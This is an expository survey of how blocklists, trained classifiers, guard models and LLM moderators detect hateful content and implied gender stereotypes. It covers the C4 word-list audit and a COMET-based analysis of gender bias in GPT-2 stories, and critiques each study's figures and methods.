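The best-documented blocklist is the one used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a huge collection of English web pages that developers used to train T5 and other language models. C4's makers started with an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They discarded fragments, placeholder text, pages that weren't in English, and every document containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

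*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. That version had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while C4 had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably in part because a long document has more chances to include a listed word.

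Dodge and colleagues grouped a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list therefore removed much more than pornography, but the other 69% of documents were not necessarily harmless, because the list also targets hateful and obscene language, which can occur in a document on any topic.

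The word list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientations than those that mentioned racial or ethnic groups. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and classed 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. By its own standard, the list was right to remove most of the sampled documents but wrong to remove a substantial minority. The sample is too small to give precise percentages.

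The differences between varieties of English were larger. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets estimated which variety each document most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents closest to African American English and 32% of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those closest to White-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes a reclaimed slur that can be inoffensive among Black speakers. However, the model classified texts rather than their authors, and because it was trained on tweets, it may misjudge other web pages. African American English accounts for 0.07% of the documents in C4, and by a rough calculation it would have accounted for about 0.11% without the blocklist, so the list explains only part of its rarity.

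The list also missed hateful content. Dodge and colleagues point out that writers can express it through innuendo and small slights, without negative keywords. They recommend that developers stop using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

### Training-data filters in 2025 and 2026

Not everyone followed that advice, although it is hard to say how many did. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to disclose little about filtering. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality content. Most evidence on current practice therefore comes from developers who choose to publish details, and they may not be typical.

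Some researchers still use the C4 list, but less strictly. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, used its German and English versions to filter the training data for a small model in both languages. They dropped a text only if more than 0.5% of its words were on the list, so that an isolated swear word would not exclude a long document. This rule keeps a 1,000-word article with five listed words but still removes a text of fewer than 200 words if it contains one. They also excluded websites on a published list of harmful addresses.

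Others have replaced the list with a trained classifier. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. Their training data includes labels for gender and sexuality-based bias, so this is one of the few filters with a stated connection to stereotypes. But because harmful examples were scarce, the developers merged all the categories into one harmful-or-not label. They then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. A bedtime story with passive girls would be removed only if it scored higher than most of the openly abusive and violent text on the web.

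Developers also still use word lists as a first stage that takes little compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) aimed to keep certain dangerous knowledge out of a model, and it sent a document to a classifier only if the document contained at least two terms from a blocklist. About 92% of the documents passed without reaching the classifier. This makes sense for technical subjects, which are hard to discuss without technical terms. If a developer used the same design for implied stereotypes, the word list would let the parking scene through before it reached the classifier, however good the classifier was.

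*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing data to refine a trained model, has the same weakness even though it uses a toxicity classifier instead of a word list. It accepts texts with low toxicity scores, rejects those with high scores, and can use a large language model for a second opinion on those in between. Since the parking scene contains nothing toxic, it would probably get a low score and never reach the language model, which might detect what it implies.

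Even when a topic has its own vocabulary, a word list that catches every relevant text also catches a lot of other text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist for finding texts about AI turning against people. The goal was to catch all 230 relevant examples in a test set while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The terms that triggered the blocklist most often were ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". Implied gender stereotypes occur in stories about cooking, driving and school, so a list meant to catch them all would need to include much of everyday English.

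The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

Tests of these filters suggest that the imbalances in C4 also occur in other web text. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to newer web text and counted the mentions of named people that were removed. The C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among people with origins in formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 3% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Two of the three toxicity classifiers also removed mentions of women at a higher rate, though they removed less overall. Women in pornography made up an unusually large share of the removed mentions, which explains part of the gap, so not all of it is due to mistakes.

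*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines both what filters wrongly remove and what they miss. The researchers tested the C4 list, a list of slurs and two classifiers, and gave 500 sentences to two annotators, who would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

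To look for sentences the filters had missed, they used guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, one guard model put 2,948, only about 1%, in its category for toxicity and harmful representation of groups. It is unclear how many of those were harmful, since the annotators would also have kept most of what the guard models flagged. Checking single sentences would also miss a stereotype that depends on a whole plot.

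### What word counts can show about a corpus

Word counts are still useful, mainly because they can reveal differences across thousands of stories that no single story shows. The stories generated by Huang and colleagues averaged about 37 words. If appearance words occurred 6 times per 1,000 words in such stories about women and 4 times per 1,000 in those about men, about 80% of the women's stories and 86% of the men's would contain none, and finding one in a particular story would be almost no evidence of bias. But 2,000 stories of each kind would contain about 444 appearance words for women and 296 for men. If the words occurred independently, chance would typically shift that difference by about 27, so it would be very unlikely to produce a gap of 148. In practice, such words cluster in the same stories, which makes the result less certain, but more stories can compensate.

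Dodge and colleagues criticized the blocklist, but they also used a word count to look for bias in C4. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". For "Jewish", 73.2% of 3.4 million such words were positive, and for "Arab", 65.7% of 1.2 million. A model built on C4 showed a similar pattern when it had to choose between people of different ethnicities in questions such as which of two women was a bad driver. Someone reading individual paragraphs would be unlikely to notice a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 points, and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The count doesn't prove that the text caused the model's bias, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge, and a positive word in a paragraph about Arabs may describe something else.

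These errors matter less for measuring a corpus than for filtering. A filter judges each document separately, so every mistake removes a harmless text or lets a harmful one through. A comparison between two groups of stories can still be accurate despite many mistakes if they affect both groups equally. For example, when "beautiful" describes a sunset, a word list still counts it as an appearance word, but it does so in stories about men and women alike, which raises both totals and leaves the difference about the same.

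Mistakes that affect one group more than the other can create a difference or hide one. One of the most frequent matches for the C4 list in Stranisci and Hardmeier's data was "dick", which is also a man's name. A researcher who used that list to compare how sexually texts portray men and women could end up counting men called Dick as sexual content. Reading a sample of the matches is an easy way to catch this, but researchers have to compare lexicon scores with human judgements to test whether readers would see the same difference.

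A developer who finds a real difference this way can't remove it by turning the same list into a filter. Deleting every story that mentions a woman's appearance would remove many harmless stories and leave fewer women in the corpus.

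## How well trained classifiers and moderation models detect implied stereotypes

A trained classifier is built from texts that people have labelled, for example as hateful or harmless, rather than from a fixed list of words. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The simplest classifiers have one number per word, so they still work much like a word list, except that training sets how much each word counts. Larger models such as BERT represent each word in a way that depends on the rest of the sentence. BERT could therefore learn to tell "the man guided the woman" from "the woman guided the man", but only if the labels in its training data depend on such differences.

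Trained classifiers and moderation models often miss implied stereotypes. Because hateful posts are rare, researchers have often collected them by searching for slurs and swear words. A classifier trained on the results gets very few examples of hateful posts without such words, so it has little chance to learn to recognize them. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) reports that in two earlier datasets gathered using lists of offensive terms, 69.8% and 73.9% of the hateful posts contained a swear word. A classifier trained on either dataset may behave much like the blocklist used to filter C4.

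### Hate speech without the keywords

ElSherief and colleagues built a dataset of tweets that contain very few slurs. They began with 4.7 million tweets from the timelines of American hate groups and kept those that contained a word typical of a group's ideology. They then removed every tweet that HateSonar, an existing hate-speech classifier, classified as offensive, and every tweet that contained a word from either of two lists of swear words and slurs. Crowdworkers labelled some of the rest, with three workers per tweet. By majority vote, they judged 4,909 tweets implicitly hateful and 13,291 not hateful, but all three workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. "Implicit hate" here includes veiled threats, sarcasm and praise for extremists as well as stereotypes.

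The usual measure of a classifier is its F1 score. It combines precision (the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag) and recall (the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HateSonar and Perspective API, a Google moderation service, were trained on explicit hate and scored 43.8 and 55.2 out of 100. Classifiers trained on the new dataset scored higher. An n-gram model, which counts words or short word sequences, scored 64.4, and the best version of BERT scored 70.4. That version found 73.2% of the implicitly hateful tweets, and 67.8% of its flags were correct.

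The published figures imply that about 36% of the test tweets were implicitly hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would score about 53. Perspective API barely beat that, and HateSonar did worse. However, HateSonar was bound to score poorly on this dataset because the tweets it recognised most easily had already been removed. ElSherief and colleagues also selected the tweets to defeat keyword detection, so the scores don't show how these classifiers would perform on an ordinary sample of posts.

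The n-gram model did surprisingly well, scoring only six points below BERT. Hate groups favour certain topics and phrases even when they don't use slurs, and a classifier can learn those cues, but a story in which a man helps a woman park contains none of them.

ElSherief and colleagues also examined 100 hateful tweets that the best model had missed. In 25, the hateful meaning depended on how the writer framed a group or person, as in a headline about "three Muslims convicted". In 19, it came from how the parts of the sentence were connected, as in "I like him and he's white", where "and" suggests a reason, much as "therefore" does in Grice's sentence about the queen. Others involved idioms (17), irony (15), coded symbols (15) or metaphor (7). Only 11 relied mainly on commonsense knowledge about social norms, such as the idea that someone who depends on others is inferior to them. That share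 would probably be higher in stories, where readers have to work out what characters are like from what they do.

The model missed 23.3% of the tweets in the stereotype category, compared with 9.3% of the ironic ones and 5.5% of the threatening ones. This doesn't necessarily mean stereotypes are harder to detect than irony, because the researchers enlarged the smaller categories partly with tweets that an earlier classifier had picked out, and they acknowledge that such tweets may be easier to detect.

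Adding background knowledge from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts, didn't help. The researchers matched words and phrases in each tweet to ConceptNet and gave the classifier the average of the matching vectors. The F1 score was 69.3, slightly lower than without the vectors. An average of concept vectors, like an average of word vectors, doesn't record who did what to whom. The result is therefore evidence against this way of adding knowledge, but only weak evidence about whether inferences from a whole event would help.

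### Identity terms and commercial moderation services

A classifier can still rely on other words after swear words are removed from a dataset. The models in *Latent Hatred* wrongly flagged harmless tweets that contained "Jew" or "Black" because these words were so common in hateful tweets.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in five commercial moderation services, using more than five million queries sent in 2024. One experiment replaced a term for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding dominant group and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Most terms for marginalised groups raised the hate score, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's service also flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. A likely reason is that training data often mention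 marginalised groups in hateful contexts. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset, annotators labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for these groups as hate speech.

The services also wrongly flagged texts that argued against hate. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of wrongly flagged texts and found that 6% to 9%, depending on the service, were counter-speech, which often repeats a hateful claim to reject it. Others used reclaimed slurs or plainly described a group.

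Yet the same services missed much of the implicit hate. For each service, the table gives the percentage of hateful texts it missed, followed by the percentage of harmless texts it flagged. Civil Comments consists of comments from news sites, and the hate in them is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Frames data contain many implied stereotypes, and ToxiGen consists of machine-generated statements about groups, mostly without slurs.

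| Service | Civil Comments | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1 / 7.5 | 25.1 / 12.9 | 51.9 / 7.2 |
| Google | 1.8 / 58.4 | 22.4 / 50.3 | 35.5 / 39.1 |
| Microsoft | 28.1 / 20.4 | 42.0 / 32.0 | 63.9 / 16.4 |
| OpenAI | 25.6 / 17.1 | 53.4 / 9.0 | 33.2 / 5.6 |
| Perspective API | 20.9 / 3.3 | 55.0 / 21.8 | 75.4 / 1.2 |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably an error. The ToxiGen sample was half hateful and half harmless, and the service's published accuracy of 70.3% would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful statements. Google's service missed the fewest texts in the Social Bias Frames data, but only by flagging half of the harmless ones too.

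Some misses result from the score threshold a service uses rather than from an inability to tell hateful text from harmless text. Perspective API missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more hateful statements but also flag more harmless ones.

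Hartmann and colleagues also estimated which words contributed most to each mistake. For the missed ToxiGen statements, these words included "lucky", "brave" and "health". Pleasant words made hateful statements look safe, which is a concern for bedtime stories because such words are common in them.

### Guard models and fine-tuned models on stereotype data

Guard models are newer classifiers that developers mostly use to check what a chatbot receives and writes. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, tested two guard models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, along with OpenAI's moderation service. One of the texts was a tweet: "I just saw a woman masterfully parallel park thats a first for me". It praises one driver and implies that women can't park. Human annotators had labelled it sexist, and OpenAI's service flagged it, but both guard models classified it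 as safe.

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of detector on 46,781 texts from twelve datasets. The first was Llama Guard 3. The second was a general language model with a written policy in its prompt, sometimes with the labelled examples most similar to the text being checked. The third was a smaller model fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled texts from the same twelve datasets. The best fine-tuned model, a version of DeBERTa, had an overall F1 score of 93.8. The best prompted model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 88.8 with ten examples, and Llama Guard 3 scored 75.2.

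High scores are easier to get here than in *Latent Hatred* because most of the texts were biased. The published error rates imply that about 74% of the test set was biased, so a program that flagged everything would score about 85. All four general models scored lower than that when given the policy without examples. Even with ten examples, the 70-billion-parameter model flagged 56% of the unbiased texts, compared with 23% for DeBERTa and 19% for Llama Guard 3. A developer who used the prompted model to filter stories would discard many harmless ones.

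The scores on individual datasets show where the guard model fails. The first three datasets in the table mainly cover stereotypes, WinoBias pairs men and women with occupations, and the last two contain hateful or toxic text. The guard model and the prompted model both received ten examples.

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 16.8 | 73.7 | 94.7 |
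| StereoSet | 35.9 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| RedditBias | 67.0 | 79.9 | 85.2 |
| WinoBias, first part | 0.8 | 41.6 | 91.8 |
| HateXplain | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| ToxiGen | 84.1 | 82.2 | 82.8 |

Llama Guard 3 detects hateful text about as well as the other models but is much worse at detecting stereotypes. This fits its purpose, which is to catch harmful conversations rather than to audit text for bias.

The table leaves out three datasets, including the one from *Latent Hatred*, because the benchmark includes only their biased texts. Without harmless texts, the F1 score reflects only recall, and a program that flagged everything would score 100. Llama 3.1's 99.0 on the *Latent Hatred* tweets is therefore not comparable with BERT's 70.4 on the original task. The scores still show how much each model missed. Llama Guard 3 found about 68% of the *Latent Hatred* tweets but only about 34% of the stereotypes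 in CrowS-Pairs, another of the three datasets, where the prompted Llama model found about 91%.

### What the labels count as bias

A high score on these datasets shows that a model agrees with the labels, which don't always measure implied bias. One StereoSet text describes a Hispanic professor and adds that he came to the country illegally. Majumdar and colleagues count this text as biased and its counterpart, in which the professor "is a legal citizen", as unbiased. These labels record whether each text agrees with the stereotype. But a writer would hardly mention that a professor is a legal citizen unless some readers might expect otherwise, so the second text may bring up the same stereotype, much as "not stupid" does for garbage men.

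The policy in the prompts works similarly. It gives "The woman is cooking" as an example of a stereotype and "The woman is physically strong" as an example of unbiased text. A detector that followed this rule would flag every story in which a mother makes dinner, although one such story implies little about women. Llama Guard 3's score of almost zero on occupations is therefore not clearly a failure, since calling a single sentence about a female secretary "safe" is defensible.

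The labels also favor fine-tuned models, which were trained on the same datasets. Majumdar and colleagues removed test texts that were very similar to training texts, but each dataset still has its own style and its own definition of bias. DeBERTa scored 100 on two of the twelve datasets, which suggests that it had learned how those datasets were put together as well as what makes a sentence biased. SafePhi, a model fine-tuned by Machlovi and colleagues, shows that high scores can fail to carry over to other datasets. It scored 0.89 out of 1 on held-out texts from the same collection as its training data and 0.85 on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. On two other datasets of offensive posts, it scored only 0.52, while OpenAI's service scored 0.73.

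### Language models as moderators in 2026

Results from 2026 suggest that explicit hate is now fairly easy to detect. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent language models on HateCheck. Each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. The models were of a kind suited to labelling text in bulk, so the most capable models may do better.

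But two of the four models missed more hate against women. Wang and Song used 421 sentence templates and changed only the group, essentially extending a gender-swap test to seven groups. The two models missed 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points more of the hateful sentences when they were about women than when they were about other groups. The models' written explanations suggest this is because they often took an insult to women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but took the same insult as an attack on a group when it concerned, say, trans people. Including a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. These sentences were openly hostile, so a model that doesn't treat them as claims about women in general seems unlikely to find such a claim in the parking scene.

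Over-flagging of identity terms looked less serious. Across all of HateCheck, the models raised more false alarms for some groups than for others, largely because the test set includes reclaimed slurs for only some of them. On the templates, which used the same wording for every group, the differences largely disappeared. This is encouraging after the commercial audit, though the two studies used different systems and texts.

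Implicit hate remains difficult to detect. *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian posts, separates explicit from implicit hate. Two fine-tuned models each had an F1 score of 84 on the explicit posts, but only 3 and 6 on the implicit ones. Implicit posts made up just 7% of the hateful examples, so the models probably had too few to learn from. GPT-5 did better, but it also flagged harmless metaphors. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), language models with ordinary prompts found 42% to 59% of the implicit hate. A system in which several model instances worked together found 75%, and its balanced accuracy of 0.86 implies that it flagged about 3% of the harmless texts. Its remaining mistakes included stereotypes that take wider social and political knowledge to recognize.

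Language models can also be too sensitive. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label about 7,800 machine-generated texts that people had already labeled. Its labels matched the human labels for 86.4% of the texts, but it labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and only 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians but 0.75 for texts about Asian people.

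Offensive words explain only some of these false alarms. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the harmless comments GPT-4o flagged contained no offensive term. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, labeled the comment "Yes you are." as toxic. When the researchers asked models to imagine who had written such comments and where, the models tended to add a political argument or a conspiracy theory. A model may therefore infer a hostile meaning that isn't there, which is the opposite of missing an implied stereotype. All eleven models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms.

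### From hostile posts to friendly stories

Most of this evidence concerns hostile posts by people rather than friendly stories by language models. The machine-generated texts in ToxiGen and HateBench are also mostly short statements about a group, and many are hateful because researchers prompted the models to write hateful text. A story in which the boy rescues the boat and the girl thanks him is neither hostile nor a statement about girls, so a classifier's score on tweets is weak evidence of whether it would detect the stereotype.

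*TriEval* (2026) asked four language models for comparable texts about people from different groups and had an automated judge look for bias. The judge found none in any of the models, although two of them, Llama 3 and Mistral, consistently described male chief executives as confident and decisive and female ones as empathetic and collaborative. The judge passed these descriptions because they were equally positive and professional. A test for negative language could not have found this stereotype, because it lay in the different compliments given to men and women.

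Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *DyMT-ESB*, studied chatbot replies in conversations about 240 stereotypes, such as the idea that women are emotional. They counted a reply as biased if it stated the stereotype or merely validated or normalised it. For three of the six chatbots, between 12% and 26% of the five-turn conversations contained at least one biased reply, depending on the chatbot and how the researchers framed the questions. The researchers then ran the conversations through ShieldGemma, a moderation model, which failed to flag some of the biased replies.

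To find these replies, Hida and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and told it which stereotype to look for. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of three human annotators (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement), almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.76). The check covered only 125 replies, and the annotators were among the study's authors. Screening stories would be harder for the judge, because a developer usually doesn't know in advance which stereotype a story might convey.

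## Using commonsense inference to find implied gender stereotypes in stories

Hida and colleagues had to tell their judge which stereotype to look for. Commonsense inference doesn't require naming a stereotype in advance, because it starts with what happens in the story. Software takes a sentence such as "the man guided the woman into the space" and generates short guesses about what the people want, how they feel and what they are like. Researchers then compare the guesses about thousands of male and female characters. Huang and colleagues believed their study was the first to use this method to look for implied gender bias in a story generator.

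### Events, relations and inferences

The guesses in their study came from COMET, a language model trained on ATOMIC, a collection of everyday inferences. To build ATOMIC, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) took about 24,000 short event descriptions from stories, books and other sources, and replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY". Crowdworkers then answered nine kinds of question about the events in their own words. Each kind of question is called a *relation*, and each answer is an inference. Relations that start with "x" concern the person who acts, and those that start with "o" concern anyone else involved. The table shows the six relations that Huang and colleagues used, with examples from ATOMIC.

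| Relation | What it covers | Event | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAttr | What PersonX is like | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | helpful, deferential |
| xIntent | Why PersonX did it | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | to be helpful |
| xNeed | What PersonX had to do first | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | put the coffee in the filter |
| xWant | What PersonX wants to do next | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | add cream and sugar |
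| xReact | How PersonX feels afterwards | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | good |
| oReact | How others feel afterwards | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | grateful |

Inferences like "deferential" matter for stereotypes. Making someone coffee is a small kindness, but at least one crowdworker thought it also showed that the person making it defers to others.

ATOMIC contains about 877,000 inferences. When other crowdworkers checked a sample, they accepted 86.2% as valid. They accepted 95.2% of the inferences about how PersonX feels, but only 78.4% of those about what PersonX is like, the lowest figure for any relation. People seem to agree less about what an event reveals about someone's character than about how it makes them feel.

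A collection can only answer questions about the events it contains, so Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, trained a model to answer them for new events. They started with GPT, an early language model, and trained it further on ATOMIC. Each training example consists of the words of an event, a symbol for the relation and the words of a crowdworker's answer, w₁, w₂ and so on. Training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

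−Σ log P(wₜ | event, relation, w₁ … wₜ₋₁), summed over the words of the answer.

The sum is small when the model gives each word of the answer a high probability. After training, a user enters an event and a relation, and COMET generates an answer.

Crowdworkers rated COMET's answers for 100 events that it had not seen in training. When COMET chose the most likely word at each step, they found 77.5% of its answers plausible, not far below the 86.2% for answers written by people. When it produced ten answers to each question, the figure fell to 56.5%, partly because the right answer is often "none" and only one of ten different answers can be "none". Bosselut and colleagues also trained a separate version of COMET on ConceptNet, the database of everyday concepts that did not improve the hate-speech classifier in *Latent Hatred*.

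None of ATOMIC's nine relations covers what an event suggests about the character of anyone but the person acting, which is an important gap for studying stereotypes. If PersonX guides PersonY into a parking space, COMET can infer that PersonX is helpful and that PersonY feels grateful. It has no relation for inferring that PersonY is a bad driver, which is what makes the scene a stereotype when PersonY is a woman. COMET could get closer only if another sentence described something she did, such as trying to park and giving up.

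### Film scripts as a first test

Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) had earlier shown, in *Event2Mind*, that inferences like these can reveal differences between men and women. They trained a model on about 25,000 events to infer people's intentions and emotional reactions, then applied it to the same 772 film scripts that researchers had used to test the power and agency frames. For example, the model inferred that Vivian in *Pretty Woman* was sad or worried when she sat on her bed, lost in thought.

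For each event, Rashkin and colleagues replaced the characters' names with placeholders and generated the ten most likely intentions and reactions. They sorted the results using LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as family or achievement. They then tested which categories were associated with male or female characters, controlling for how much text each character had and correcting for the number of tests.

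Women's intentions more often involved friends, family, food, the body and sex, while men's more often involved achievement, power, risk, anger and death. Other characters tended to feel good after a woman acted and sad or angry after a man did. This fits stereotypes of caring women and competitive men, although plot can also contribute to these differences, since a war film, for example, will have many angry men.

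### From a spaghetti dinner to a list of traits

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on ROCStories, a collection of 98,161 very short stories about everyday life. They then gave it titles from a part of the collection that they had set aside, and it wrote the 9,796 stories in their study. Their paper illustrates the analysis with a story about Tina, who makes spaghetti for her boyfriend. It takes a lot of work and she is proud of it. He eats the whole plate and says it was good. Tina then tries it, finds it disgusting, and is touched that he pretended to like it. The analysis has five steps:

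1. Software finds all the words that refer to the same character. It groups "Tina", "she" and "herself" together, and "her boyfriend" and "he" in another group.
2. The character with the most mentions counts as the protagonist, so Tina is the protagonist. Her pronouns identify her as female.
3. The software records whether each character is the subject or the object in each sentence.
4. It replaces the characters with placeholders, which turns the first sentence into "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA."
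5. COMET generates inferences from each sentence. In this example, they include that the protagonist is friendly and wanted to feed someone, and that CharacterA is grateful.

The third step is to determine which relation applies to whom. When the protagonist acts, xAttr gives her traits, xReact gives her feelings, and xIntent, xNeed and xWant give her motives, while oReact gives the feelings of others. When someone else acts, oReact gives the protagonist's feelings.

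The second step excluded about 42% of the generated stories because the software couldn't determine the protagonist's gender. Huang and colleagues put the human-written stories with the same titles through the same steps.

COMET receives one sentence at a time, so it misses what a reader infers by combining sentences. In the example, a reader needs several sentences to learn that Tina is a poor cook and that her boyfriend is kind enough to lie about it. COMET also couldn't use a later sentence revealing that the man in the parking scene is the car-park attendant. The placeholders remove information too, since cooking for a boyfriend can suggest something different from cooking for a boss or a child.

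### How inferences become scores

To find out whether the inferred traits fit a stereotype, Huang and colleagues compared them with word lists for appearance and intellect, using the association score S(x, L), a trait's average similarity to the words on a list. For power, they followed an earlier study of GPT-3 stories and used the direction from weakness words (B) to strength words (A). If e(a) is the vector for a word a, the direction is

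power = (1/|A|) × Σ e(a) − (1/|B|) × Σ e(b).

A trait's power score is the cosine between its vector and this direction.

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers instead of 300. Suppose the strength words have an average vector of (2, 2) and the weakness words an average of (−1, 2). The power direction is the difference, (3, 0). If COMET infers that one protagonist is "confident", with the vector (3, 4), the cosine with the power direction is (3 × 3 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 3) = 0.6. If it infers that another is "needy", with the vector (−4, 3), the cosine is −12/15 = −0.8. The appearance score is a word's average cosine with the words on an appearance list. If "pretty" has a cosine of 0.7 with one word on a two-word list and 0.5 with the other, its score is 0.6.

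Huang and colleagues then standardised the scores by subtracting the overall average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average power score in the example were 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.5, "confident" would become 1.0 and "needy" −1.8. Finally, they took the median separately for male and female protagonists. The medians show which group scores higher, but not whether the stories present either group as powerful in absolute terms.

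For feelings, they looked up the inferred words in a lexicon that rates each emotion for pleasantness and excitement. For motives, they used LIWC categories, as Rashkin and colleagues had done, and controlled for the number of words.

### What the stories conveyed about men and women

Male protagonists had higher intellect scores than female protagonists in both the generated and the human-written stories. Female protagonists had higher appearance scores in both, and this gap was wider in the generated stories. GPT-2 therefore seems to have exaggerated a pattern in the kind of stories it learned from. Huang and colleagues also calculated power scores, but they don't claim that these differed between men and women.

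Male and female protagonists felt about equally good and equally excited after they acted. Differences appeared only in how characters affected one another. Female protagonists were more likely to make others feel good, and male protagonists became more excited in response to what others did. The paper's conclusion describes the first difference as women being "more positive" when they interact with others, but the analysis concerned the other characters' feelings.

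In the generated stories, women's motives more often involved family, the body, sex and "discrepancy" (LIWC's category for words like "should" and "would"). Men's motives more often involved leisure, money, power, risk and death. Anxiety, death and risk correlated with gender in the generated stories but not in the human-written ones.

The finding about power is easy to misread because two measures are called "power." Men's *motives* more often fell into LIWC's power category, meaning they seemed to want power or act because of it. The power score for *traits* was meant to measure whether they came across as powerful.

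### Weighing the results

The method still depends on lexicons to interpret the traits that COMET infers from events. Using COMET improves on counting the story's words, because it can distinguish the two parking sentences that contain the same words and can produce a word such as "helpful" that the story never uses. But the lexicons cover only the categories that the researchers chose. None covers driving, so a tendency to portray women as bad drivers would not show up as such.

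The intellect and appearance scores also may not separate a trait from its opposite. As Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021) mention in *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*, models of word meaning typically treat opposites such as "hot" and "cold" as closely related. "Stupid" may therefore be quite similar to the words on an intellect list, and "ugly" to those on an appearance list. A high appearance score shows that a character's traits concern looks, whether good or bad, and a character described as stupid could in principle get a high intellect score. The power score is less likely to have this problem because it subtracts the weakness words.

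The inferences also vary in quality. Of the six relations Huang and colleagues used, oReact was the least accurate in COMET's own evaluation, with 69.8% of answers plausible under the most favourable setting. Both of their findings about feelings depend on it. The relation for the protagonist's own feelings, xReact, was the most accurate at 92.2%, and it showed no difference between men and women. oReact's lower accuracy weakens the evidence for the findings but doesn't refute them, because random errors would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. Huang and colleagues also report no significance tests for the scores on traits and feelings, although they do for motives.

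Huang and colleagues don't report checking whether readers would find COMET's inferences plausible for these stories or notice the same differences between men and women. COMET learned from short phrases about PersonX, averaging fewer than five words. The anonymised stories contain longer sentences, such as "It took a lot of work, but Protagonist was very proud", so COMET's earlier ratings may not apply to them.

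#### The 68% classifier

To show that the differences are substantial, Huang and colleagues trained BERT to guess a protagonist's gender from the inferences about the whole story. The model was right for 68.15% of the test stories. They conclude that the bias is strong enough to reveal gender.

How impressive BERT's accuracy is depends on what share of the test stories were about men. Of the 5,697 generated stories with a gendered protagonist, 3,619 (63.5%) were about men. BERT would beat a program that always answered "male" by less than five percentage points if the test set had the same proportions, and by 18 points if half of its stories were about women. The paper doesn't say whether the test set was balanced or how large it was. If it contained a tenth of the stories, about 570, chance would typically shift the accuracy by about two points, so even the smaller advantage would probably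 be real, though modest for a claim of significant bias.

The gap between the 68.15% and the word-count classifier's 57% accuracy on the anonymised text may not mean that COMET's inferences contain much more information about gender than the words do.

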